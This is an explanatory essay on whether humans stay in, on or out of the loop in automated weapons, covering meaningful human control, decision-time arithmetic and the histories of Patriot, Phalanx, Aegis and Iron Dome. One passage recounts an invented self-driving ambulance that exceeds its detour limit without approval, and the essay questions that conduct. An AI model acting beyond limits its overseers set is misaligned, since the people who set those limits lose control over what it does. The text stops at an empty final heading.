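# The military shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop control

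## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe a person's role when a weapon attacks. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages a target only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets once someone has activated it, and no one can step in. Some authors call this "off the loop".

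The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into only two groups, those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop" came later and has become the name of a policy. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, told a Senate committee that US forces had to get away from "human in the loop" and towards "human on the loop", so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance".

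### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single attack, from the first detection of a target until impact or until someone calls it off. Dividing it into five steps is enough to show where the three arrangements differ.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors find an object and show it to the operator | Sensors find an object; the operator watches the display | Sensors find an object; nobody need be watching |
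| Identify | Software may suggest what it is; the operator can check | Software classifies it; the operator can question the result if time allows | Software matches it to a stored description of a target |
| Decide | The operator approves this engagement | Software selects the target; the operator may veto | Software selects the target, within limits people set before activation |
| Fire | The weapon fires only after approval | The weapon fires unless the operator halts it | The weapon fires |
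| Abort | The operator withholds approval, or recalls the weapon if it accepts a recall | The operator halts this shot or the next one | The weapon stops only by its own rules, such as a time limit |

One way to tell "in the loop" from "on the loop" is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, whereas one with a human on the loop shoots. If the radio link breaks, a weapon that needs approval waits, but a supervised weapon carries on with the human out of the loop, unless its designers made it stop when the link drops.

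Weapons in the first column can be heavily automated. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets rules for US weapons, calls them "semi-autonomous". Such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank them, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, in which onboard systems steer the weapon through the last part of its flight without an operator. The operator must still choose the target.

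The American term for an on-the-loop weapon is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". Operators must be able to end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor could meet this standard even after failing to prevent the first few wrong shots.

Usage is inconsistent beyond these definitions. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, applies "semi-autonomous" to the on-the-loop case, whereas the Pentagon uses it for the in-the-loop case. The entry also discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area. A commander turns the gun on and could turn it off again, but the entry does not count this as on-the-loop control because the gun selects and engages targets by itself. It groups the gun with the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, defences that may allow human control but react far faster than any person.

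That answer conflates whether someone is watching with a switch at hand and whether that person could ever use it in time. "On the loop" describes only the arrangement, so a gun whose attentive supervisor is always too late is still on the loop, and the supervisor's inability to act in time needs a separate name.

### One weapon, several modes

The same hardware can fit more than one of these categories. DiNapoli quotes the lawyer Brian Cox on a system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". Air-defence batteries such as the American Patriot have an automatic mode, in which they fire at targets that meet their criteria unless the operator stops them. With that mode off, they fire only after approval.

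The label therefore describes how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. For this reason, US policy exempts a weapon from the Pentagon's special senior review as "semi-autonomous" only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. The British training card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, produced with the UK defence ministry's laboratory Dstl, adds that the level of human involvement can change during an operation. A data sheet therefore shows what a weapon can do, but not how the crew had set it on a given occasion, let alone whether the operator had any real chance of changing what happened.

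### Where to draw the loop

Two careful people can agree on a weapon's mode and still disagree about which label applies. The standard example is the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) describes a launch. The pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find a "track", meaning a moving object in the air, establishes by various means that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best path to intercept it.

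The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but out of it if it covers only the last part of the flight, when the missile finds its target on its own. The British card adds to the confusion by defining "in the loop" as human input at every stage, a condition no pilot meets after launching a missile like this.

The Pentagon's directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. This seems the right approach, but the pilot controls which aircraft the missile hits only to the extent that the pilot can predict what will be in that part of the sky some seconds later. The missile could still hit an airliner that strays into its view, however the weapon is classified.

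DiNapoli observes that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if the loop is only managing speed and distance. The terms become harder to apply as orders become more general. As US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall described pilots "calling plays" for uncrewed aircraft that fly with them, and it is unclear whether such a pilot is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. The sensible remedy is to define the loop as a single engagement and ask whether a person approved it. By this definition, the AMRAAM pilot is in the loop, but a pilot who sends a drone to hunt for whatever it finds is not.

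### What makes control meaningful

None of the loop terms sets a standard for how well the person must do their part, so a recruit who presses "approve" without looking at the screen is still in the loop.

Meaningful human control is an attempt to supply such a standard. It means control by a person who has the time, information and power to change the outcome, though there is no agreed legal definition. The ethicist Wood (2026) credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36. Moyes called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and wanted such control over "individual attacks", but gave little detail. The UN's expert group on these weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

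The usual conditions are clearer than the definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four from earlier surveys. Operators need training and a system that gives them clear, reliable information about itself and its surroundings. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they see before doing so. The weapon has to behave predictably, which takes good design and a lot of testing. Finally, a chain of responsibility has to run from the first design until the weapon leaves service.

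An inspector can check training, test results and lines of responsibility in peacetime, but how much time the operator will have becomes clear only during an attack and depends partly on the enemy. A weapon can therefore meet most of the requirements on the list and still leave its operator too little time to do anything.

People also disagree about *when* the control has to happen. Wood objects that if a person must be able to step in throughout, the demand for meaningful control amounts to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. He proposes that people instead control a weapon by limiting in advance what it may attack, where, and for how long. He compares this to a thermostat that he can set only in the early morning. Wood argues that if a colleague who gets ill from cold visits later, when the thermostat has cooled the room, the thermostat was still under his control all along and he is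 at fault for not thinking ahead.

This is persuasive as an account of blame but weaker as an account of control, since the colleague still gets ill and nobody could do anything about it after breakfast. How much that matters depends on how much can change between setting the limits and the strike. Perhaps very little can change over a patch of open sea in ten minutes, but a great deal can change in a town over a day. There, the person who launched the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

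The United States uses a different phrase, requiring that its weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no general requirement for a human in the loop, although some officials cite one. "Judgment" is looser than "control" because a commander can exercise it before activation, when deciding whether to use the weapon, and then leave the weapon alone. What counts as "appropriate" is not fixed and can differ between weapons and situations.

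In practice, the phrases differ less than the diplomatic dispute over them suggests. The Pentagon also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request new input. DiNapoli concludes that the department already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though in scattered form. That may be a little generous, because the rules cover information and the power to intervene fairly well but guarantee no minimum time for a decision.

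Hepworth and colleagues would replace the word "control" with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, in which an officer states an operation's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. In their proposal, the machine takes the subordinate's place. They argue that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy worth having and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt.

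The paper illustrates the idea with an invented story. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle, with orders to report back and recommend a course if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves it once it is under way. The paper treats this as initiative within the commander's intent, which is hard to fault for an ambulance. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could answer it. If a weapon had exceeded a limit on whom to attack in the same way, later approval would not have helped the people it hit.

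### Control in name only

A supervisor who is always too late has nominal control, which is the formal power to approve or stop an attack without the time or information to judge it. Wood notes that pressing a button to release a weapon does not show that the operator understands the situation or the machine's limitations. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins doubts that being on the loop will let anyone pause, reflect and stop a machine as Stanislav Petrov could. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

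Automation bias is an operator's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can cause harm even when the operator has plenty of time and the contrary evidence is on the screen. Nominal control, by contrast, arises from the situation and would affect even the most sceptical officer. Hepworth and colleagues write that operators who over-trust a system fail to notice errors and malfunctions. They also warn of under-trust, in which operators leave useful functions idle and add to their own workload.

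The two are hard to tell apart from outside. If a log shows that the operator approved every proposal, the operator may have had no time to check them, may have stopped checking, or may have checked conscientiously and found nothing to reject because the machine was very good.

### How the human role shrinks

A crew guarding an ammunition depot against drones might approve each shot. Its role can shrink through a change of mode, when someone turns on automatic fire and the crew moves from approving shots to stopping them. The change is visible, and the crew can reverse it.

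The human role can shrink through prior authorisation, in which a person approves a class of targets, an area and a period in advance, instead of each shot. A commander might clear the system to attack any drone of a certain type over the depot until dawn. Under the US definitions, a single decision can still count as selecting a target when it covers many aircraft. An operator who picks out a particular flight of enemy aircraft has selected a target, because those aircraft are already there and form a "specific target group". An operator who names only a model of aircraft has not, because the weapon will apply that description to whatever turns up.

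Human control can also weaken without any change on paper. A crew might stay in approval mode but face forty drones where it used to face two. Each prompt stays on the screen for a couple of seconds, and approval becomes a formality as the operators learn to press the button because they have no time for anything else. An inspector who read the manual and the standing orders would still record a human in the loop.

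## When is there too little time for a person to decide?

A crew can approve each shot only if the attack leaves enough time. A few measurements give a rough estimate of this decision window, which is the number of seconds left after subtracting the time needed for detection, machine processing and the interceptor's flight. If a person needs longer than that to judge a target, shot-by-shot approval will fail however good the crew is.

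### Working out the window

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at distance D, flying straight at the ship at speed v. The crew must destroy it before it comes within distance R, because debris from a closer hit can still damage the ship. The missile takes (D − R)/v seconds to get from D to R.

The interceptor has to reach R at the same moment. At speed u it needs R/u seconds, so it must leave the ship that much earlier. The ship's computers also need a time m to turn radar echoes into a track, classify it and aim. The crew gets what remains:

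decision window = (D − R)/v − R/u − m

If the answer is negative, even a fully automatic defence would be too late to hit the missile at R. The formula assumes constant speeds, a direct approach and a single shot, so it will not predict a real battle, but it does show what uses up the available time. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne identified the same constraints for the US Navy: short detection ranges, long reaction times and slow interceptors.

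When a missile flies just above the sea, the curve of the Earth limits D. A radar h1 metres above the sea can detect a missile at a height of h2 metres from up to about 4.12(√h1 + √h2) kilometres away. The square roots appear because the distance to the horizon from a height h is roughly √(2ah), where a is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one, which gives the factor of 4.12.

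A radar at 20 metres therefore sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 km. The other inputs are illustrative. R is 5 km, the interceptor flies at 900 m/s and the computers take 8 seconds. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 75 seconds to reach the 5 km line. The interceptor's flight takes 5.6 seconds and the computers take 8, which leaves the crew about 62 seconds. A missile at 800 m/s takes 28 seconds to reach the line, which leaves the crew about 15.

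Real missiles fall in this range. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010), a thesis on defending destroyers, lists the speeds and attack heights of several anti-ship missiles and assumes a radar 17 metres up. On those figures, a French Exocet flying 3 metres above the water at Mach 0.9 takes about 79 seconds to travel from the horizon to the ship. A Russian Sunburn flying at the same height at Mach 3 takes about 24 seconds. The older Silkworm approaches at 100 metres, so it is in view for over three and a half minutes. These times run to impact, so the crew has less time than this to decide.

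The window shrinks further if the ship needs time for a second shot in case the first misses. Smith assumes that the ship fires, checks the result and needs ten seconds before it can fire again. In the illustrative case, this cuts the window against the slower missile from 62 seconds to about 41. Against the faster missile, the ship would have to fire its first interceptor about seven seconds before the missile came over the horizon. Even with no human in the loop, the ship could not wait to see whether the first interceptor had worked before firing a second, though it could fire two together.

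Crews have fought on timescales like these. Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) quotes the American destroyer's commander, Jeremy Robertson, as saying that dealing with a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. He was speaking to reporters and left the starting point vague, so the figure is only a loose check on the formula. He also credited "pre-planned responses", which suggests that the crew had decided much of what to do before any missile appeared.

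### Too many targets

The examples so far have involved one missile at a time. If several targets appear together and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each engagement, a 62-second window is long enough to approve 12. The window against the faster missile, 14.7 seconds before rounding, is long enough for only two, because the third approval would finish at 15 seconds.

Drones show that speed and numbers put separate pressures on the person deciding. The table adds two drones, also with illustrative inputs, and keeps the same interceptor speed, processing time and 5-second approval.

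| Threat | Speed | First seen at | Closest acceptable hit | Decision window | Targets one operator can approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 5 km | 62 s | 12 |
| Supersonic missile | 800 m/s | 27.6 km | 5 km | 15 s | 2 |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 15 km | 5 km | 186 s | 37 |
| Small drone | 20 m/s | 500 m | 100 m | 12 s | 2 |

A single attack drone leaves the operator three minutes, long enough to look at it, ask a colleague and look again. If forty arrive at once, the operator runs out of time before assessing the last three. The time available also depends on how far away the crew can detect a weapon, not just on its speed. The small drone flies at a fortieth of the supersonic missile's speed but leaves less time because nobody sees it until it is 500 metres away.

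A saturation attack has more simultaneous targets than the defence, or its operators, can handle one by one. 19FortyFive's *A U.S. Navy Guided Missile Destroyer Battled Houthi Missiles and Drones* reports that the Carney shot down 15 drones and four missiles over ten hours in October 2023, an average of about one every half hour. The targets presumably came in clusters, but the total alone is a poor measure of how hard-pressed anyone was. If all 19 had come over the horizon together, they could have overwhelmed an operator approving them in turn.

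Ousborne noted that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that attackers could time to arrive almost together, by adjusting their thrust or flying routes of different lengths. His main concern was the ship's equipment. Many ships had few fire-control channels, the radar beams that guide interceptors to their targets. Automating approval would relieve the operator, but a ship with two free channels still could not guide ten interceptors at once.

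Software can assess large numbers of targets far faster than people can. *Data-Fusion-Based Algorithm for Assessing Threat Levels of Low-Altitude and Slow-Speed Small Targets* (2025) timed two methods of ranking drones by the danger they pose. Both took under 14 milliseconds for eight targets and under 70 milliseconds for 200. An operator spending 5 seconds on each of the 200 would need almost 17 minutes. However, the test timed only the ranking, and a fast ranking doesn't show that the targets are drones rather than birds.

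A jammed or broken radio link is a third pressure, and it can defeat even an operator with one target and plenty of time.

### How long people take

The 5-second approval is an assumption, and whether it is generous depends on what the person has to do. Research on partly automated cars, which sometimes ask the driver to take over, gives a lower bound. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times end at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, when the driver may not yet have understood the situation.

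Liang and colleagues point out that a minority of drivers need far longer than the mean to take over. If a crew's average decision time just fits the window, the crew will still be too late fairly often.

Pressing a button takes less time than regaining control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two separately over 540 trials. Drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.9 seconds to get the car under control. In the slowest case, the second stage took 21 seconds. An operator who presses "approve" after three seconds may likewise still be working out what is on the screen.

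Judging an unfamiliar situation takes longer still. In *Police Perfection*, 96 police officers worked through ten scenarios, six of them military. On average, they took 22 seconds to feel that they understood what was happening and another 14 to choose and commit to a course of action. A missile crew drilled for one kind of attack should be much quicker than 36 seconds. But the drill helps less when the target is not what the crew expects, which is when a human check is most valuable.

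If each decision took 36 seconds, one operator could handle one subsonic missile from the table or five attack drones. The supersonic missile or the small drone would arrive before the operator had made a single decision. A window of 12 to 15 seconds is long enough to press a button but probably too short to make sense of anything surprising, so a crew in that position may have only nominal control.

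The operator also has to notice the target. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) had 51 students monitor a simulated naval radar screen showing at most ten aircraft. The students sorted the aircraft by threat, ranked the hostile ones by urgency and fired at them. During the task, some aircraft that had seemed harmless turned hostile. Students working without a special aid failed to act on 13% of these within 15 seconds, which is also all the time available against the supersonic missile.

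Other students had a table beside the radar that listed every change. They missed 15% of the changes, a difference that could be due to chance, but they found the work more mentally demanding and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship. Extra information on the screen can evidently take up the time it was meant to save, although the same kind of table did help people whose only job was to spot changes. Trained operators would presumably do better than students, but the simulation was also easier than work on a real ship, since firing took two clicks and there was nobody to consult.

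More time does not guarantee a decision either. Station HYPO, a naval history blog, gives a timeline of the Iraqi attack on the American frigate USS Stark in 1987. The crew had been following the Iraqi jet for about an hour. When it locked its radar onto the ship, an operator asked to send a warning, and the officer in charge of the defence told him to wait. Five minutes later the pilot fired an Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant surface contact. The missile needed about two minutes to arrive, so the crew had more time than in either of the illustrative missile cases, but they did not understand what they were looking at.

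### What the arithmetic supports

Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. A lone operator who has to judge each missile cannot keep up with two or three supersonic missiles arriving together, and may not keep up with even one if it is in any way unusual. In *Trust in the Machine*, the US Navy officer Montgomery (2019) argues that policy-makers who insist on human judgement have relied on outdated assumptions about the time available, and the figures support this for the fastest threats.

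Late detection can also leave a person too little time to decide. Montgomery opens with a fictional attack in which Mach 3 missiles sink a destroyer whose weapons were set to wait for permission, and the crew has less than five seconds after the alarm sounds. By Smith's figures, even a sea-skimming missile at that speed takes about 24 seconds to arrive, so about 19 seconds had passed before the alarm. Montgomery blames the loss on slow people, but late detection would also have sunk the ship, since automatic weapons cannot fire at a missile the radar has not found.

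Earlier detection is often the better remedy. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could in principle detect the same missile, flying at a height of 5 metres, from about 235 km away. If the aircraft could pass a reliable track to the ship, the window against the 800 m/s missile would grow from 15 seconds to more than four and a half minutes. A real radar may not detect such a small object at that distance, and an aircraft cannot stay up indefinitely, but even part of the extra time would change what a crew could do.

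Faster computers help in the same way. Cutting the processing time from 8 seconds to 2 gives the person watching for small drones 18 seconds instead of 12. Ousborne described radar upgrades that would cut the time to form a track from several seconds to less than one. This kind of automation gives people more time to decide, so a navy can automate heavily without giving up human approval.

Adding operators is a reasonable way to handle a swarm of slow drones that radar detects early, but a poor way to handle a fast missile, because it lets a crew deal with more targets while giving each operator almost no extra time. Two operators who divide the targets without overlap can approve fire on 24 subsonic missiles in 62 seconds, compared with 12 missiles for one operator. Against a lone supersonic missile, the second operator has the same 15 seconds as the first.

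Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop does not give them more time to decide either. The weapon no longer waits for approval and may fire as soon as it is ready, so a supervisor has to spot a mistake before then to prevent a wrong shot. Firing without waiting may well save a ship when a missile is seconds away, but it does not improve anyone's chance of recognising that a target is an airliner.

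*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, favours "management by consent", in which the operator approves each action. Cowen and Williams think this keeps people alert and so reduces automation bias. They make an exception when the available time is close to zero. This seems about right, although the time it takes to understand the target should be subtracted first, which makes the exception a good deal wider than it sounds.

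People can still decide beforehand when an attack would leave them too little time. Montgomery describes how the crews of American ships with the Aegis air-defence system write "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort radar tracks by features such as speed, height, course and response to an electronic identity check. The crew prepares them before a deployment and should revise them when the ship moves to a new region. If the crew lets the system fire on these rules, the rules amount to prior authorisation, and the people who wrote them had days to think instead of seconds. Ousborne recommended in 1993 that operators set doctrine in advance because they could not expect to react to each threat in real time.

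Rules written in advance depend on the crew knowing what it will meet, which is hardest near a coast. Ousborne noted that land clutter and short distances reduce the warning time there, and that airliners and merchant ships fill the radar picture. The short warning gives a crew close to shore the strongest reason to let the system fire on its own, but the traffic makes it hardest to write a rule that fits only enemy missiles.

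## How did missile defence move to automatic fire?

Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first American ballistic missile defence system to enter service. Ballistic missiles leave the atmosphere before falling on their targets, and Safeguard was designed to hit Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there were no airliners to hit by mistake. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), people authorized the start of an engagement, and the computer then controlled most of it.

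Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air defences for more than 35 years. He thinks this much automation suited Safeguard because the computer was less likely to mistake one object for another at such high altitudes, and because commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of error. He calls the system "near-autonomous", meaning that people watched it loosely and could overrule it. Safeguard therefore had a human on the loop, at least in theory.

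### Patriot's two modes

The US Army introduced Patriot in January 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft. It covers lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly and radar tracks are much easier to misread.

In both semi-automatic and automatic mode, the radar first detects an object and the computer classifies it. The crew then adds information the radar cannot supply, such as reports from other units, and checks the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system then needs approval to fire, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless halted. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

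Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only a small change from its predecessor, Hawk, but its automatic mode was a large one. An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard. One remark is weak evidence of that origin, but it is consistent with how the mode behaved. Automatic mode was close to all or nothing, and once it was on, operators had few chances to influence the computer's choices.

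Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot. But Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s, and the early results showed that its engagement rules were "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The designers had left it in because it was available and might help in a Cold War emergency.

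In its first years, Patriot could fire by itself, but its crews had instructions to approve every shot. The move to automatic fire came seven years after the equipment made it possible.

### Why the Scuds changed Patriot's use

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Iraq fired such missiles, called Scuds, during the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, intercepting one involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part directly, and semi-automatic mode did not automate enough of those steps. The crews therefore switched to automatic mode.

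This choice was defensible. Hawley himself thinks that defending against large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation. He also warns against supervisors who trust the machine too little and hold it back until the attack overwhelms them. The objection to automatic mode in 1984 had concerned ordinary air threats in a crowded sky, not ballistic missiles such as the Scud.

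Problems began when the Army extended its confidence in Patriot from Scuds to all other targets. Hawley mentions several anecdotes from the war in which Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft and nearly fired on them, though it shot none down. The Army was pleased with the system after the war and made automatic its preferred operating mode. It also cut crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and he says the developers he spoke to ignored his advice.

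His account calls for some caution because he is describing an argument that he lost and that later events settled in his favour. He also declines to discuss how many Scuds Patriot really destroyed, but his explanation does not depend on the number. The Army's belief that automatic mode had worked was enough to change how it used the system.

The US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, reversed this change in 2003. After Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, the Air Force took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this and says the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. The Air Force still held authority over each shot when he wrote in 2017, although the equipment had improved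 since 1991.

### Phalanx and the last two kilometres

Anti-ship missiles gave navies their own reason to automate. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, connect the sinking to a wave of new short-range ship defences, including the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. The US Navy tested a prototype in 1973 and first fitted the gun to a carrier in 1980.

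Automatic aiming was older. In the Second World War the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight worked out how far ahead of an aircraft to shoot, but a gunner still had to follow the aircraft and fire. Phalanx can do the whole job, in these steps:

1. A search antenna measures the direction, distance, speed, heading and height of the objects around the ship.
2. The computer discards anything moving away. For the rest, it checks whether the object is on course to hit the ship or could still turn and do so, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum.
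3. If the object passes these tests, the gun swings round to face it. About 8 km out, a second antenna takes over, with a narrower but far more precise view.
4. The computer waits until the chance of a hit is greatest, when the target is roughly 2 km away. Depending on the setting, the gun then fires or the computer recommends firing to the operator.
5. The gun fires 75 rounds a second. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim to bring the two together.

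The last step is a feedback loop, which is what control engineers originally meant by "loop", and no human could usefully take part in it. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. Human control therefore depends mainly on whether a person or the system starts the firing.

The crew decides in advance whether to activate the Phalanx gun, whether it may fire by itself, and what range of speeds counts as threatening. Phalanx cannot exchange identification signals with aircraft, so it cannot recognise a friendly one. A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at a speed within the threatening range can therefore meet every test for firing. The crew can avoid shooting at friendly aircraft by keeping them away or turning off automatic fire, but both precautions depend on somebody anticipating the problem.

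A crew can also be too cautious with an automatic weapon. When an Iraqi pilot attacked the frigate Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx could have engaged the missiles automatically. It did not fire because the crew had left it in standby, as they did not expect an attack.

Official descriptions of Phalanx can be hard to interpret. Bode and Watts quote Lord Astor of Hever, who told Parliament on behalf of the British defence ministry in November 2014 that people acquire nearly all targets in British operations. He named Phalanx as an exception, but said that even there "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Yet the ministry's doctrine describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters".

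Both can be true in two ways, and Lord Astor's wording is consistent with either. British crews may approve each burst and leave automatic mode off, which keeps a human in the loop. Or switching the gun to automatic may count as authorising whatever it later shoots, which is prior authorisation with a human on the loop.

### Aegis and its rules

Aegis, whose development also began in the 1970s, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. The US Navy describes Aegis as a complete weapon system "from detection to kill".

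The system has different levels of automation. Under manual control, operators choose the targets and fire. In the semi-automatic settings, the computers do more of the preparation, but a person must still take the final step. In the fully automatic setting, unless someone intervenes, the ship launches missiles at tracks that match rules set by the crew.

These rules are the "doctrine statements" that Montgomery describes, and they make Aegis more flexible than the automatic mode Hawley criticises in Patriot. Suppose a crew allows automatic fire only at objects that are very fast, very low, heading for the ship and not responding to requests for identification. Aegis would fire at a sea-skimming missile automatically, with an officer on the loop, but it would need the officer's approval to fire at a slow aircraft at 5,000 metres, which would put the officer in the loop.

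Control then depends on how broadly the crew writes the rule. If they drop the condition on height, the system might fire at fast aircraft they never meant to target, even with the same console setting. An investigator would need the text of the active rules as well as the name of the mode to know how much the crew had delegated.

The settings crews use in combat are mostly secret. Bode and Watts say only that Aegis can run in automatic mode "in certain circumstances". The commander of the Carney credited pre-planned responses for his ship's success against Houthi missiles, but such a response could mean automatic fire or a well-drilled officer firing manually.

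### What do Iron Dome's operators do?

Israel built Iron Dome to stop short-range rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket after launch and its computer calculates where the rocket will land, so the battery can save interceptors by not firing at rockets that will fall on open ground. This calculation already determines which rockets the crew has reason to fire at.

Outside accounts of the crew's role differ. Bode and Watts cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, *Losing Humanity*, which discusses Iron Dome along with Phalanx. It found that human involvement, "when it exists at all", consists of accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. That description covers every arrangement from approving each shot to having no role.

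In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, attack munitions instead of people and let a human override them. Human Rights Watch, however, had earlier said that a human has only seconds to do so.

These descriptions don't establish what an Israeli crew does in a heavy barrage. To settle that, it would be necessary to know whether the battery fires when the operator does nothing. The available evidence suggests only that Iron Dome automatically identifies which rockets are threats and that its operators have a brief role, though exactly what they do is uncertain.

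### How widespread are these systems?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in 2017 that 89 states operate air defence systems. The estimate does not show how many of those states ever let a system fire automatically, so it is a poor guide to how far human control has receded.

Bode and Watts looked more closely at 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. They relied on public material, including manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry fact sheets, news reports and existing databases. For each system they recorded its history, its upgrades and its automated functions. Where they could, they also recorded its response time in automatic mode and the number of targets it can track or engage at once, as rough indicators of how much room a human has to act.

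| Type | Systems in the catalogue | Purpose | Reported examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in | 11 | Last defence of a ship or base, out to about 15 km | Goalkeeper, Pantsir-S1 and three others respond in about 6 seconds |
| Area defence | 11 | Protecting a region or a group of ships | Russia's S-400 responds in 9–10 seconds and can engage 36 targets |
| Ballistic missile defence | 6 | Intercepting ballistic missiles in flight | An Indian system may need a person only to abort an interception |

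Bode and Watts chose the leading producers of such weapons and included systems that had shot down airliners, as well as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had called unproblematic. Because this is not a random sample, the catalogue is better evidence of how automation developed than of how common it is.

Bode and Watts found that missile defence moved to automatic fire mostly in small steps, as successive upgrades automated more tasks. Operators had less to do, but their remaining work was hard because they had to understand a fast and complicated process well enough to interrupt it. Bode and Watts argue that decades of these changes have created an unspoken norm under which states treat a very small human role as acceptable.

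Bode and Watts have stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second. A six-second response shows how fast a system can go from detection to firing when no operator delays it. In manual mode, the same system would wait for an operator. They acknowledge that the rules of engagement are largely unknown and that armed forces might not use their weapons' automatic functions. Patriot before 1991 is a good example. To show that a norm exists, one would want standing orders or logs of actual engagements, which armies rarely publish.

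Their labels also slightly understate the human role. They class an operator who must approve a target chosen by the computer as "on the loop", arguing that at machine speed approval becomes a veto with a time limit. But if the operator freezes, a weapon that needs approval will hold its fire and one subject only to a veto will not, even though the two feel alike to someone with four seconds to think.

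Upgrades do not always reduce the operator's role. The French company Thales added an infrared camera to its Crotale system. It says the image lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which is not possible from a radar blip. Thales has an interest in promoting its own product, but the claim is plausible. If there is time to look, the image gives the operator a better basis for deciding not to fire.

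### Hypersonic missiles and Golden Dome

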